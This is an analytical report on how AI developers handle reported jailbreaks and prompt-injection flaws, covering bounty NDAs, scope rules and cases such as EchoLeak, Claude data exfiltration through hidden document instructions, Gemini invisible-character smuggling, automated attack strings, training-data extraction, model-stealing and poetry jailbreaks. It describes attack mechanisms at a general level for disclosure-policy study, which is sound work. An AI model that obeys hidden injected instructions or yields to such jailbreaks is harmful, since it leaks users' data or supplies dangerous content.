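Participants in Anthropic's programme may tell people that it exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to disclose any jailbreaks ("even resolved ones"), the questions, the models tested or details of the classifiers. According to OpenAI's announcements, an NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications in its biology rounds.

Neither company defends these terms at length in its announcements, but there is a good case for some secrecy. A report on a biological jailbreak may contain dangerous instructions, and readers could use the jailbreak to get more. Anthropic's safeguards report describes a publicly known universal jailbreak as the most important threat the company faces. Anthropic expects a highly effective one to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, and publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed adds to those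 days. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that NDAs address a serious risk.

They object that the silence has no end, whereas a software embargo lasts a few months and lets the finder privately warn other affected companies in the meantime. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the AI companies' NDAs go well beyond such an embargo and protect the companies' reputations more than public safety. They quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when it might not pay. Commenters on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, were mostly critical of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 round. One user with a strong interest in the subject wrote that signing an NDA "is a lot to ask". If many skilled people feel the same way, the companies are testing their safeguards against weaker attackers than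 they could be.

A developer could reply that a fix for a jailbreak is seldom complete. An old prompt might give an attacker a useful start, or still work on another company's model. This is a good reason to keep prompts and harmful answers secret for a long time, perhaps permanently, but not to stop a participant from writing that he got past the safeguards in March and that the developer fixed the problem in June.

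Anthropic itself has described the kinds of technique that beat its classifiers, with illustrations, and named the winners of the public challenge. It evidently thinks general descriptions of jailbreaks are safe to publish, but under its terms participants need its permission to publish one.

The secrecy could also slow fixes. Anthropic's list of factors that determine how it responds to a jailbreak, and how quickly, starts with whether the jailbreak is publicly known. This is sensible, because more attackers can use a public jailbreak. But a participant who thinks the company is taking too long can't set a deadline and then publish, as Google Project Zero does with software flaws.

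It is also unclear whether a participant may warn a second company. Suppose a red-teamer finds a prompt that works on both Claude and GPT-5.6 and submits it to Anthropic. On a plain reading of the terms, he needs Anthropic's consent to tell OpenAI. He might argue that he is reporting a finding about OpenAI's model, or that he discovered the prompt before he signed. If he would need a lawyer to settle the question, he probably won't tell OpenAI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position legally ambiguous and want NDAs to cover only prompts and harmful outputs, with exceptions for governments and other affected developers. Anthropic already takes reports of jailbreaks for cyberattacks without an NDA, through a separate channel that doesn't pay.

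### Who decides what counts

Both companies grade the reports themselves. Anthropic pays according to criteria at its "sole" discretion, and OpenAI gives partial awards at its discretion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that participants can't see the grading rubric. They also think companies have a motive to mark reports down, because developers like to boast that their models withstood outside testing, and a successful report undermines that claim.

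They offer no example of a report that either company graded unfairly. In its published tests, Anthropic regraded doubtful cases and paid two people it owed nothing, which suggests the opposite. But Anthropic chose to publish those results, and they are little evidence of how it treats an ordinary report in the standing programme.

The NDA makes grading disputes harder to settle. A participant whose report fails can't show it to an independent expert or ask other red-teamers whether they would have passed it. Critics on Hacker News complained that participants have no recourse. OpenAI's security bounty is a little better in this respect, because OpenAI promises a detailed explanation when it lowers the severity of a reported flaw.

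The programme pages of OpenAI and Anthropic don't give the number of participants, the share of reports that succeed, the sums paid or the time taken to fix each jailbreak, so outsiders can't use these figures to judge the programmes. OpenAI may have paid its $50,000 reward several times or not at all since July 2026.

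## Prompt injection: when a model flaw is treated as a security bug

The application forms and lasting NDAs are for people who find jailbreaks, but someone who uses prompt injection to make an AI assistant leak a customer's data can usually report it through the developer's ordinary security channel and publish the details after a fix. The two attacks exploit much the same weakness, since in both the model follows text it should have refused or ignored.

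Companies distinguish content problems from security flaws by their effects. Most developers would call it a content problem if a pupil talked the school's AI tutor into solving his homework, but a security flaw if hidden text in a worksheet made the tutor send his marks to a stranger. Microsoft (2025) describes theft of users' data as one of the most widely demonstrated effects of such hidden instructions.

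### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, spent about three months studying how it works, and in January 2025 they found that an outsider could steal data from it by emailing an employee. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Copilot could find the email while searching for material to answer his question, and then follow the instructions in it. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) reports that the attack could expose the employee's chat history and any document Copilot had retrieved for him.

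Aim reported the flaw to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which told the researchers it was "super groundbreaking", according to Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Aim waited for Microsoft to deal with those before publishing on 11 June. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May.

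Microsoft rated the flaw Critical and gave it the number CVE-2025-32711, as TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports. It scored 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws. Microsoft publicly thanked Aim and said the flaw had not affected any customers. Goldman does not mention any payment to Aim.

Adir Gruss, Aim's technology chief, told Goldman that five months was on the "(very) high side" for a fix. He thought the delay was partly because the flaw was so new, and it took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them. But in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a commentary on Aim's post, Willison (2025) called the flaw an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. Microsoft apparently had too few people who knew how to fix this kind of flaw, even though it had already added AI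 flaws to its severity ratings 17 months before Aim's report, including a category for manipulating a model's answers (Microsoft, 2023).

Under Google Project Zero's 90-day rule, the details would have come out in April, when Microsoft's fix was still incomplete. Aim probably protected customers by waiting, but the delay also left them exposed for longer without knowing it.

EchoLeak's CVE number is a little surprising, because Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and customers had nothing to install. OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVE numbers to flaws it fixes on its own servers. Microsoft's customers can use the number to look up EchoLeak and see that it is fixed.

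In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe the attack as a chain of several bypasses. One got the email past Microsoft's prompt injection classifier, much as a jailbreak gets past a classifier for harmful requests. Others got past ordinary web controls meant to keep data from leaving. Microsoft therefore had to repair conventional code as well as defend the model.

### Claude's file service

On 26 May 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to Anthropic that its coding tool, Claude Code, could leak data. Anthropic rated the flaw (CVE-2025-55284) High, with a CVSS score of 7.1, and had fixed it by 6 June. In *Claude Code*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, Rehberger thanked the company for acting quickly.

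Rehberger's next report was about Claude, which Anthropic had given limited internet access while it ran code. He found that instructions hidden in a document could make Claude copy a user's past conversations to an attacker's account through Anthropic's own file service. He reported this through HackerOne on 25 October. An hour later, Anthropic closed the report as "explicitly out of scope", saying it was a model safety issue.

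Rehberger disagreed and published, leaving out the exact instructions that worked. On 30 October he updated Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* to say that Anthropic had confirmed that leaks like this were in scope and that it should not have closed the report, and that there had been a "process hiccup". SecurityWeek also reports that Anthropic reversed its decision after he published. His timeline includes no date for a fix and no mention of payment.

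Closing the report may well have been one reviewer's mistake, since Anthropic had treated a similar leak as a serious vulnerability five months earlier. The mistake would be understandable. Anthropic's documentation already warned that Claude could be tricked into sending data to outsiders, and advised users to watch it and stop it if it did something unexpected. A reviewer could easily conclude from this that the company had accepted the risk. But a user who asks for a summary of a document is unlikely to watch every step. A less prominent researcher might also have given up after the first reply.

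Reopening the report didn't lead to a quick fix everywhere. Willison (2026) noted in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that in January 2026, more than eleven weeks after Rehberger's report, the security firm PromptArmor used the same file service to take files out of Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product. Oasis Security also used the service in an attack on Claude.ai. By the time Oasis published, Anthropic had fixed the hidden prompt injection that started the attack but was still working on the leak through the file service, according to VPN Central's *Claude flaws could have exposed chat data*.

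This contradicts the usual account of AI flaws, in which conventional code is easy to patch and the model is hard to fix. Rehberger had even suggested fixing the flaw by letting Claude's code contact only the logged-in user's account.

Anthropic has since revised the rules of its security bounty. The May 2026 version excludes "model content and responses", with jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations as examples, but doesn't mention prompt injection. A reviewer still has to work out that this exclusion doesn't cover a leak caused by a model's response. Anthropic may also pay $100 for a report that leads only to a new warning in the documentation. Flaws in previews and beta versions count as "non-core" for the first month, which presumably lowers the reward when a new agent has had the least testing.

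### Hidden characters in Gemini

On 18 September 2025, FireTail, a company that sells security monitoring for AI, reported a flaw in Google's Gemini assistant. Language models can read some text characters that don't appear on a screen. Viktor Markopoulos, the researcher who found the flaw, used such characters in calendar invitations. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, which he wrote under the name vict0ni, describes how Gemini then gave the user a false organiser and a different meeting link, even if the user had never accepted the invitation.

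Google replied that it would take no action, and FireTail published its findings. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google as saying that the attack "can only result in social engineering", which means tricking a person rather than breaking into a system. Google added that a fix "would not make our users less prone to such attacks". It decided that this was not a security bug, so it offered no patch. Neither BGR nor Markopoulos mentions a reward.

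Google has a point, because a scammer can also put a false name in plain sight, but a user who sees it has a chance to become suspicious. Here Gemini told the user something different from what his calendar showed, and he had no reason to compare the two. Cyber Security News reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the characters, while Grok and DeepSeek were vulnerable like Gemini. If three competitors could remove them, the fix was probably not very difficult.

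Some coverage made the flaw sound worse than what Markopoulos had shown. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) warns in its headline that the flaw could send sensitive information to a stranger. His demonstration on Gemini changed what the user was told about a meeting, but no private data left the account. Google might have responded differently if private data had leaked. *The Trifecta*, a report by the security company Tenable, says that its researchers found three ways to get private data out of Gemini products and that Google fixed all three.

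Gemini remained vulnerable to a related trick. FireTail's *Peek a boo 🫣 emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (2026) reports that text hidden in emoji worked on Gemini and, on the second attempt, on Grok, but failed on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's assistant. FireTail sells a product that protects against this attack, but anyone with accounts on the six services could repeat the test.

### Where companies draw the line

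Red Hat, which sells business versions of open-source software, classifies unexpected model behaviour as a security vulnerability only if it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Otherwise, it calls the behaviour "AI safety". The large developers word their rules differently but divide reports in a similar way.

| Company | Accepts as a security or agent flaw | Excludes or handles separately |
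|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Outside text that hijacks a user's agent, or makes it leak data, at least half the time | Jailbreaks, and content-policy bypasses with no demonstrated harm |
| Google, October 2025 | Changes to a victim's account or data, leaks of sensitive data, some phishing | Jailbreaks and other content issues |
| Microsoft | Manipulated answers, rated by their "resulting security impact" | Content issues |
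| Anthropic, May 2026 | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations |

According to Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs*, Google classes hidden instructions that make a Google Home device unlock a door as a "rogue action", and those that send summaries of a user's emails to an attacker as data theft. Reports of data theft from one of the main products can earn up to $15,000 before bonuses. SecurityWeek lists prompt injection among the programme's exclusions, but Google evidently pays for it when it has one of these effects.

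*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that Google prefers to receive reports of content problems through its feedback buttons because they automatically record details, such as the model version, that its safety teams need for long-term training. This is a sensible way to collect bad answers, but leaks also depend on the model version, and Google accepts reports of leaks through its bounty.

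Other arguments for the distinction are stronger. A data leak has an identifiable victim, and a reviewer can confirm it by checking whether data passes between two test accounts. A company needs a biologist to judge whether an answer about a pathogen is dangerous. Leaked data also needs a route out, which programmers can often close without changing the model, whereas the answer to a jailbreak goes straight to the person who asked for it.

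However, closing a route doesn't fix the underlying weakness. Gruss told Goldman that agents handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", and that a lasting solution would need either extra controls or a new design. So prompt injection, like jailbreaking, isn't a discrete bug. OpenAI tells researchers that it pays for bug fixes and can't reward "general product improvements", according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. Yet it accepts reports of prompt injection because it can act on individual cases. It could apply the same reasoning to individual jailbreaks.

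### Where the line is arbitrary

Rehberger's report on the file service included something very like a jailbreak. Claude followed his hidden instructions on the first try but then began refusing them as suspicious, so he had to find a way around the refusal. This workaround was treated as part of a security vulnerability because the attack moved someone else's data. If he had used it only to get a forbidden answer for himself, it would have been out of scope.

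Google also treats phishing inconsistently. It pays for reports of certain flaws that let an attacker plant convincing content on a Google website, because visitors may trust a fraudulent page that seems to come from Google. A user may trust a false meeting link for the same reason when Gemini reads it out, but Google called that social engineering. At the time of FireTail's report, Google also had a bounty for abuse risks, which it defined as features that can cause "unexpected damage to a user or platform" when used in unexpected ways. The hidden characters seem to fit that description.

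Companies also differ in how they treat leaks of their own confidential information. John Russell, a security engineer, reported four issues in Microsoft Copilot, including prompt injection that revealed its system prompt, the company's standing instructions to the model. Microsoft replied that none of them met its criteria for a vulnerability, according to TecnetOne's *Copilot and prompt injection*. OpenAI pays for reports of answers that expose proprietary information about its models' reasoning. Both decisions may be reasonable, since a system prompt is usually less valuable than that information, but a researcher could hardly have predicted them from the words "security impact".

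A report of even a clear leak of customer data may earn nothing if the company already knows about the problem. Willison noted that in November 2025 Google listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection in Antigravity, its coding tool, as "known issues" it was working to fix, which made reports of them ineligible for a reward. Anthropic warns that it will probably close some reports about Claude Code's permission prompts as duplicates while it prepares a broader fix. Companies have long declined to pay twice for the same bug, but "data theft through prompt injection" covers many different attacks, and listing them all as one known issue gives outsiders little reason to look for the worst ones.

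OpenAI's 50 per cent threshold makes particularly little sense for agents, because one malicious email can reach many of them. If an attack works one time in ten and a thousand people's assistants read the same email, about a hundred people would lose data. That rate would make the attack well worth a criminal's effort, but OpenAI's rules would not require the company to pay for the report.

A report's classification also determines what its finder may say afterwards. Under its security bounty, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. It supports researchers' right to publish if they agree the timing with the company and wait for written confirmation, and says it "will never attempt to restrict" reports of similar flaws to other organisations. A researcher who finds a data leak affecting both Claude and ChatGPT can therefore warn OpenAI straight away, but participants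 in Anthropic's private jailbreak programme may not be free to do the same.

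## Academic attacks on deployed models, and what the companies did

University researchers who attack AI models usually publish their results as papers. No NDA binds them outside the bounty programmes, so they decide whom to warn and how long to wait before publishing. Three papers from 2023 and 2024 drew different responses from the companies. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, then both at Google DeepMind, worked on all three with people from several universities.

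### Automated attack strings

Until 2023, people devised most jailbreaks by hand. Zou, Wang and colleagues automated the work in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Their program searched for a string of characters that made a model likely to agree to almost any forbidden request it was added to. The search needs access to a model's weights, so they ran it on models that anyone can download. Many of the strings also worked on closed chatbots.

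The team tried 388 harmful requests. At least one of their strings got a harmful answer from GPT-3.5 for 86.6 per cent of the requests, and from GPT-4 and the first version of Claude for nearly half. Google's PaLM-2 failed on 66 per cent, though the team let it answer each request eight times and counted a single harmful answer as a failure. Claude 2 failed on 2.1 per cent. GPT-3.5's figure may be high partly because one of the models the team used to search for the strings, Vicuna, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

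Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their methods before publishing on 27 July 2023. Metz (2023), writing in the New York Times, reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had learned of the methods only earlier that week. According to Ubergizmo (2023), the companies blocked the specific exploits in the paper, as the researchers had expected. But the researchers had also released their code. One of them, Zico Kolter, told Metz that people could create "as many of these attacks as you want in a short amount of time".

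Kolter and his colleagues doubted that anyone could fix the underlying weakness. Experts had spent nearly a decade on similar attacks against image recognition, and their best defences were slow, made the systems less accurate and stopped only a narrow range of attacks. The team expected filters to fail too, since they had always failed for images. That prediction now looks a little too pessimistic, since the winners of Anthropic's public challenge took a long time to beat its classifiers. But *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks, each adapted to its target, still got past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

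### Training data from ChatGPT

On 11 July 2023, while working on something else, Nasr noticed that ChatGPT responded oddly to a repetitive prompt. Nearly three weeks later, he and his colleagues found that long stretches of its output matched text in a public collection of web pages, which meant ChatGPT was printing parts of its training data.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports the extraction of more than 10,000 different passages of training data from ChatGPT for $200. The team estimated that a larger budget would produce over ten times as much. To rule out text that the model had made up, they counted only passages of at least 50 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) that exactly matched text in a nine-terabyte collection from the web. The passages included personal information about dozens of people.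 OpenAI had said that a hundred million people used ChatGPT every week, but as far as the team knew, none of them had noticed this vulnerability.

The researchers sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August, waited the usual 90 days, and published on 28 November. 404 Media reported that OpenAI had patched the flaw. When 404 Media's journalists tried the attack, ChatGPT refused the request.

The team's post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, explains why this was only a partial fix. A company can stop this exploit by filtering out similar prompts, but that doesn't fix the underlying vulnerability, which is that ChatGPT has memorised some of its training data and an unusual prompt can make it abandon its normal chatbot behaviour. Prompts that look nothing like the first one might have the same effect.

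Later work confirmed this. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) presents two ways to get training data out of models like ChatGPT, one more than the first paper. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) finds that copyrighted text can still be extracted from commercial models despite their safeguards. GPT-4.1 took more attempts, about 20 times as many in one comparison, and eventually refused to continue, so some safeguards evidently help. These researchers, too, notified the companies and waited 90 days.

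### The last layer of a model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) went after one of the companies' own secrets. In its last step, a language model turns a list of *h* internal numbers into a score for each of the *l* tokens it could write next. The number *h* is the model's width, which gives a rough idea of its total size and is much smaller than *l*. Meta's LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 possible tokens and a width of at most 8,192.

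An attacker can work out the width because the two numbers differ. Suppose a school issues reports with fifty marks each, but calculates every mark as a weighted sum of the same three test scores. Once an outsider has seen three sufficiently different reports, he can reproduce any other report by combining them, and he can conclude that there were three tests. A language model's list of scores is **W**·*g*, where *g* is the list of internal numbers and **W**, the model's last layer, is a table of *l* rows and *h* columns. However many lists an attacker collects, at most *h* of them are independent. With enough lists he can also work out **W**, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

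OpenAI and Google didn't show customers the full list of token scores, but they offered programmers one setting that reported the probabilities of the most likely tokens and another that raised or lowered the scores of chosen tokens. Using both settings, the team could reconstruct the list. They recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. They also found the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for $200 and $800. They estimated that recovering the whole last layer of those versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but chose not to do it.

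OpenAI gave permission for these tests in advance and confirmed the results. At its request, the team didn't publish the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. According to the team's post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they thought of the method in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial models. In December they warned every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several that weren't. Google changed its service after 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited the use of the two settings together. Anthropic had never let customers adjust the scores, so the attack didn't work on its models.

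The attack remains possible, but without that combination it costs about ten times as much.

### Why the fixes differed

OpenAI and Google could defend against this attack by changing a setting outside the model. They could have removed the setting that adjusts scores, but some programmers rely on it to control what a model writes, so blocking the combination took less away from customers.

A developer can't do this with attack strings, because attackers type them into the same text box that customers use. The weakness is in what the model has learned. Training the model to resist one batch of strings may not protect it from the next, and Zou and colleagues didn't know whether a model trained this way would stay as useful.

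Self-interest may also have played a part. An attacker who copies a model takes the developer's property, and the Edinburgh survey found that companies accept reports of this more readily than almost any other kind. But OpenAI also had good reasons to stop ChatGPT from printing people's phone numbers and copyrighted text, and it had 90 days' notice, yet it seems to have patched only the exploit. Three cases with overlapping teams are limited evidence, but they suggest that a company's response depends at least as much on where a flaw is as on who it hurts. More notice would probably have changed little for the attack strings, because researchers had already spent a long time on the same problem in images.

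### Joint papers, access and careers

These papers are only loosely academic. Seven of the ten people who wrote the ChatGPT paper worked at Google DeepMind, some while also holding a university post, so a competitor's staff helped find OpenAI's leak. Nine of the fourteen who recovered the last layer also worked at Google DeepMind, and one worked at OpenAI. Such collaborations go back at least to *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020), in which researchers from Google, OpenAI, Apple and four universities extracted hundreds of passages from OpenAI's GPT-2. Researchers also move between universities and companies. Eric Wallace, for example, was at Berkeley for that paper and the ChatGPT one, but at OpenAI by the time of the work on the last layer.

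These ties make disclosure easier. A researcher with a colleague at OpenAI doesn't have to rely on a feedback form. The team could hardly have verified the width of a secret model without OpenAI's help.

Companies also influence what researchers measure. Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models because these were the only commercial models they could get advance permission to test. Google's PaLM-2 was vulnerable too, but the published costs and error rates for commercial models are all for OpenAI's. Readers therefore learned much more about OpenAI's vulnerability than Google's, though this needn't reflect any wish to protect Google.

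Money and access, such as Google's planned research grants and the free use of Claude in Anthropic's private bounty, could have a similar effect. Researchers who hope for a grant, or whose accounts could be banned, have a reason to avoid embarrassing the company. The three papers don't read as though their authors held back, but most of those authors had secure jobs at a large company and so had less to lose than a doctoral student would.

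Academic careers also reward being first. The paper on the last layer won a best paper award in 2024 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, according to TWIML AI's *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model with Nicholas Carlini*. Another team had independently found the same flaw at about the same time. Researchers who wait 90 days for a company to respond risk someone else publishing first, and may miss a conference deadline.

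### Whom researchers tell

Recent papers differ widely in how they handle disclosure. *ADVERSA* (2026) covers attacks on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but its author notified none of them because "no novel technical vulnerability was identified". The successful approaches were already well known, and the author withheld the exact prompts.

*REPRO* (2026), which describes a program that improves attack prompts automatically, gives similar reasons: its harmful requests come from public test sets that companies already use, and its techniques come from published work. These reasons are not very convincing, because a test set shows a developer what people might ask for but not which new method will get an answer. The paper also presents the program as its scientific contribution, so it evidently treats something about the program as new. The researchers intend to notify companies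 in future when they find attack structures that nobody has reported before.

Other researchers did report their attacks to the companies. One team contacted OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026 about the work in *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026), and the process was still going on when they submitted the paper. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) describes an attack on five classifiers. The researchers told all the companies concerned in October 2026 and released the paper the same month, before any of them had replied. It would be unfair to blame the companies for not replying, since they had a few weeks at most.

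The handling of *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) is harder to excuse. The researchers emailed Anthropic's user safety address in April 2026 and again on 20 May, and got no meaningful feedback. They could find no other channel for reporting jailbreaks, so they wrote to individual safety researchers whose email addresses they found on Anthropic's papers, and were assured that the report would reach the right teams. OpenAI's support staff thanked them and passed their findings on. They reported to Google twice, using the tool inside Gemini. The paper came out in September.

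These are individual examples. The closest thing to a survey, *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), covers a slightly different field, reviewing 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. In three of them, the researchers had contacted the model's developer about dangerous capabilities they had observed. Many of the others may have had nothing to report, as an agent can attack a test network without anyone jailbreaking it. But all the papers reporting coordinated disclosure were preprints, which had not gone through peer review, so reviewers and editors evidently don't insist on disclosure.

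### Embargoes for flaws that nobody can fix

An embargo is usually meant to give developers time to write and install a patch, a reason that applies less well to a weakness like the one behind the attack strings, which might last for years. Zou and colleagues argued for publishing in full because the method was simple and close to earlier work, so any determined team could have found it, and because people were already sharing handmade jailbreaks online.

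The embargo also delayed useful advice. Nasr and colleagues warned companies not to train models for privacy-sensitive uses without extreme safeguards. A hospital planning in August 2023 to train a chatbot on patients' letters would not have seen that warning until late November. The embargo didn't keep the exploit entirely secret either. Several people had independently found the same odd behaviour in early August, and at least one posted about it, though none realised that the text was training data.

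However, a company can usually block the specific exploit, and publishing a working prompt before it has done so needlessly helps attackers. At the speed Anthropic reports for adjusting its classifiers, an embargo of two or three weeks would be long enough for many jailbreaks, and 90 days seems longer than necessary for most. But according to the post on the ChatGPT attack, people who are shown an exploit tend to make the smallest change that stops it, and a deadline of any length gives a company even more reason to do so.

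The best compromise is probably to publish the weakness early and withhold the working prompts. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) comes close to this. Its public material describes the tests and includes cleaned-up prompts, while the full transcripts go only to the affected companies and, in confidence, to peer reviewers. The authors can also supply a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint that lets an auditor check that everyone received the same unaltered files.

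This works less well when describing the weakness gives away the exploit. The ChatGPT attack was so simple that a reader could have repeated it from a one-sentence summary. Embargoes also don't help much with models that people have already downloaded. Nasr and colleagues sent early drafts to the makers of several such models, who could use the findings only in their next release.

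## One finding, many developers

When a researcher sends the same jailbreak to several companies, their replies form a rough natural experiment in how different companies respond to the same finding. The comparison is rough because a jailbreak seldom works equally well on every model, and a company whose model barely fails has less reason to answer.

### Twenty poems and nine companies

The widest comparison comes from Icaro Lab, a joint project of Sapienza University of Rome and DexAI, which the regulatory news service MLex describes as an AI safety evaluation company. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) disguised harmful requests as poems. They wrote 20 by hand, in English and Italian, and sent each poem once to 25 models from nine companies. Sixty-two per cent of the answers were unsafe.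 They then had a language model turn 1,200 requests from a standard safety test into verse, which raised the share of unsafe answers from 8 to 43 per cent.

Before publishing, the researchers wrote to all nine companies and offered them the full set of prompts. Only Anthropic had replied by the start of December, saying it was reviewing the study (Farrant, 2025, *Poetry can trick AI chatbots into ignoring safety rules, new research shows*). The table gives each company's share of unsafe answers. The figures for handwritten poems are averages across the company's models.

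| Company | Handwritten poems | Standard requests in prose | Same requests in verse | Replied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 92% | 10% | 72% | No |
| Google | 88% | 9% | 66% | No |
| Mistral AI | 87% | 22% | 71% | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | 80% | 6% | 62% | No |
| Moonshot AI | 75% | 6% | 52% | No |
| Meta | 70% | 8% | 47% | No |
| xAI | 40% | 12% | 35% | No |
| Anthropic | 30% | 2% | 5% | Yes |
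| OpenAI | 26% | 2% | 9% | No |

The companies with the most to fix didn't reply. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe answer to every one of the 20 poems, while Anthropic had the lowest rate of unsafe answers of any company in the larger test. OpenAI's lack of a reply is easier to understand, because 23 of its models' 26 unsafe answers to the handwritten poems came from two models that anyone can download, and OpenAI can't recall the copies. Its three GPT-5 models gave the other three.

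One reply out of nine is weak evidence that Anthropic handles reports better than the others, since the right person may just have happened to open the email. The lack of other replies is stronger evidence that a high failure rate alone doesn't get a company to answer.

The companies had some reason to doubt the numbers. The team counted an answer as unsafe if it complied with a harmful request, even if the content would have helped no one. Three AI models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three were among the 25 being tested, though people also checked 600 of the answers. Bisconti and colleagues believe the true rates are probably higher than those they report, but they also cite research showing that AI judges tend to exaggerate. Still, a company that accepted the offer of the prompts could have run 20 poems through its own model in a few minutes and read the results.

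Companies may also have felt that the finding taught them little. In The Irish Times' *Fooling AI with poetry* (2026), Piercosma Bisconti himself calls poetry just one of many styles that get past safeguards. The article also describes how researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania got harmful answers out of six models for less than $50. If almost any change of style works, blocking poems won't achieve much. But the table suggests the problem isn't hopeless, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already made their models far more resistant to verse than Google had.

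By May 2026, the Italian researchers had used poetry to jailbreak 31 systems, according to The Irish Times. That total doesn't show whether any of the original 25 had become more resistant.

Journalists got even less response than the researchers did. eWeek's *AI's Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* reports that Meta declined to comment, and WIRED heard nothing from Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic, according to its article in the AI Incident Database. Anthropic had told the researchers that it was reviewing their study, so a company's silence towards journalists is a poor guide to what it does with a report.

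### Reports that went nowhere

Fire, Elbazis and colleagues described a similar experience in *Dark LLMs* (2025), six months before the poetry study. The team, at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, started with a jailbreak that someone had posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier. It still worked on many leading models. The researchers developed it into a universal jailbreak that worked on nearly all the models they tried, and reported it to several large companies through bounty programmes and direct messages. Several never replied. Others said that jailbreaks were outside the scope of their bounties and suggested another channel.

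Fire and colleagues don't name the companies or give dates or success rates, so readers can't use their account to compare developers. They also don't say whether they tried the other channels. The replies are less revealing than the age of the original jailbreak, which had been public for months on a site where a forum devoted to jailbreaking ChatGPT had about 141,000 members. A developer that monitored such sites wouldn't have needed a report.

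Scope rules can't explain why Rich Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply from SpaceXAI, then called xAI, when he reported a jailbreak in October 2025. He had written to the address the company gives for model issues. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, his email contained screenshots of several answers obtained with a universal jailbreak, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. The following month, xAI was among the eight companies that didn't answer the poetry team. Two unanswered reports in such a short time suggest that nobody was reading the inbox closely, though someone may have read both and acted on them without replying.

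Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may be one reason for such silence. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's records of its models' risks might later help plaintiffs prove negligence. The explanation is plausible, but ignoring an email doesn't get rid of the record, because the finder still has a copy and the automated reply is evidence that the message arrived.

A company may also understand a report and decide to change nothing. In April 2026 LayerX, a cybersecurity firm, found that Claude would attack a computer network if the user claimed to be testing its defences. LayerX told Anthropic, but the loophole was still open weeks later, according to The Irish Times. The newspaper's explanation is that a block would stop criminals but also companies testing their own networks. Anthropic's spokeswoman instead said that Claude has many layers of protection and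 that getting past one doesn't get past the others.

If the newspaper is right, Anthropic had a better reason for leaving the flaw open than any company could have for ignoring a chemical weapons jailbreak, because fixing that kind of jailbreak would affect hardly any honest customers. But Anthropic could ask users to prove that they control a network before Claude attacks it, rather than block everyone or believe everyone. Web services similarly ask people to prove that they own a domain name.

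### The same report from a different sender

In November 2024 a researcher named Kuszmar found he could get past ChatGPT's safeguards by confusing the model about which period of history it was in. He called the jailbreak Time Bandit. heise online's *ChatGPT* reports that when he contacted OpenAI, the company referred him to its bounty platform, Bugcrowd, but OpenAI's bounty there excludes jailbreaks. He also tried several American authorities, including the FBI, which showed no interest.

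He then went to CERT/CC. The trade publication SC Media reports that he had tried to reach OpenAI directly without success. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December and 45 days later, on 30 January, published its note *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). By then OpenAI had supplied a statement, and the note describes the problem as mitigated.

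OpenAI sent Kuszmar to a programme that didn't accept his Time Bandit report, but dealt with the same report when CERT/CC delivered it. This is in one respect a cleaner comparison than the poetry study, because the finding and the company stayed the same and only the sender changed, although it involves a single developer.

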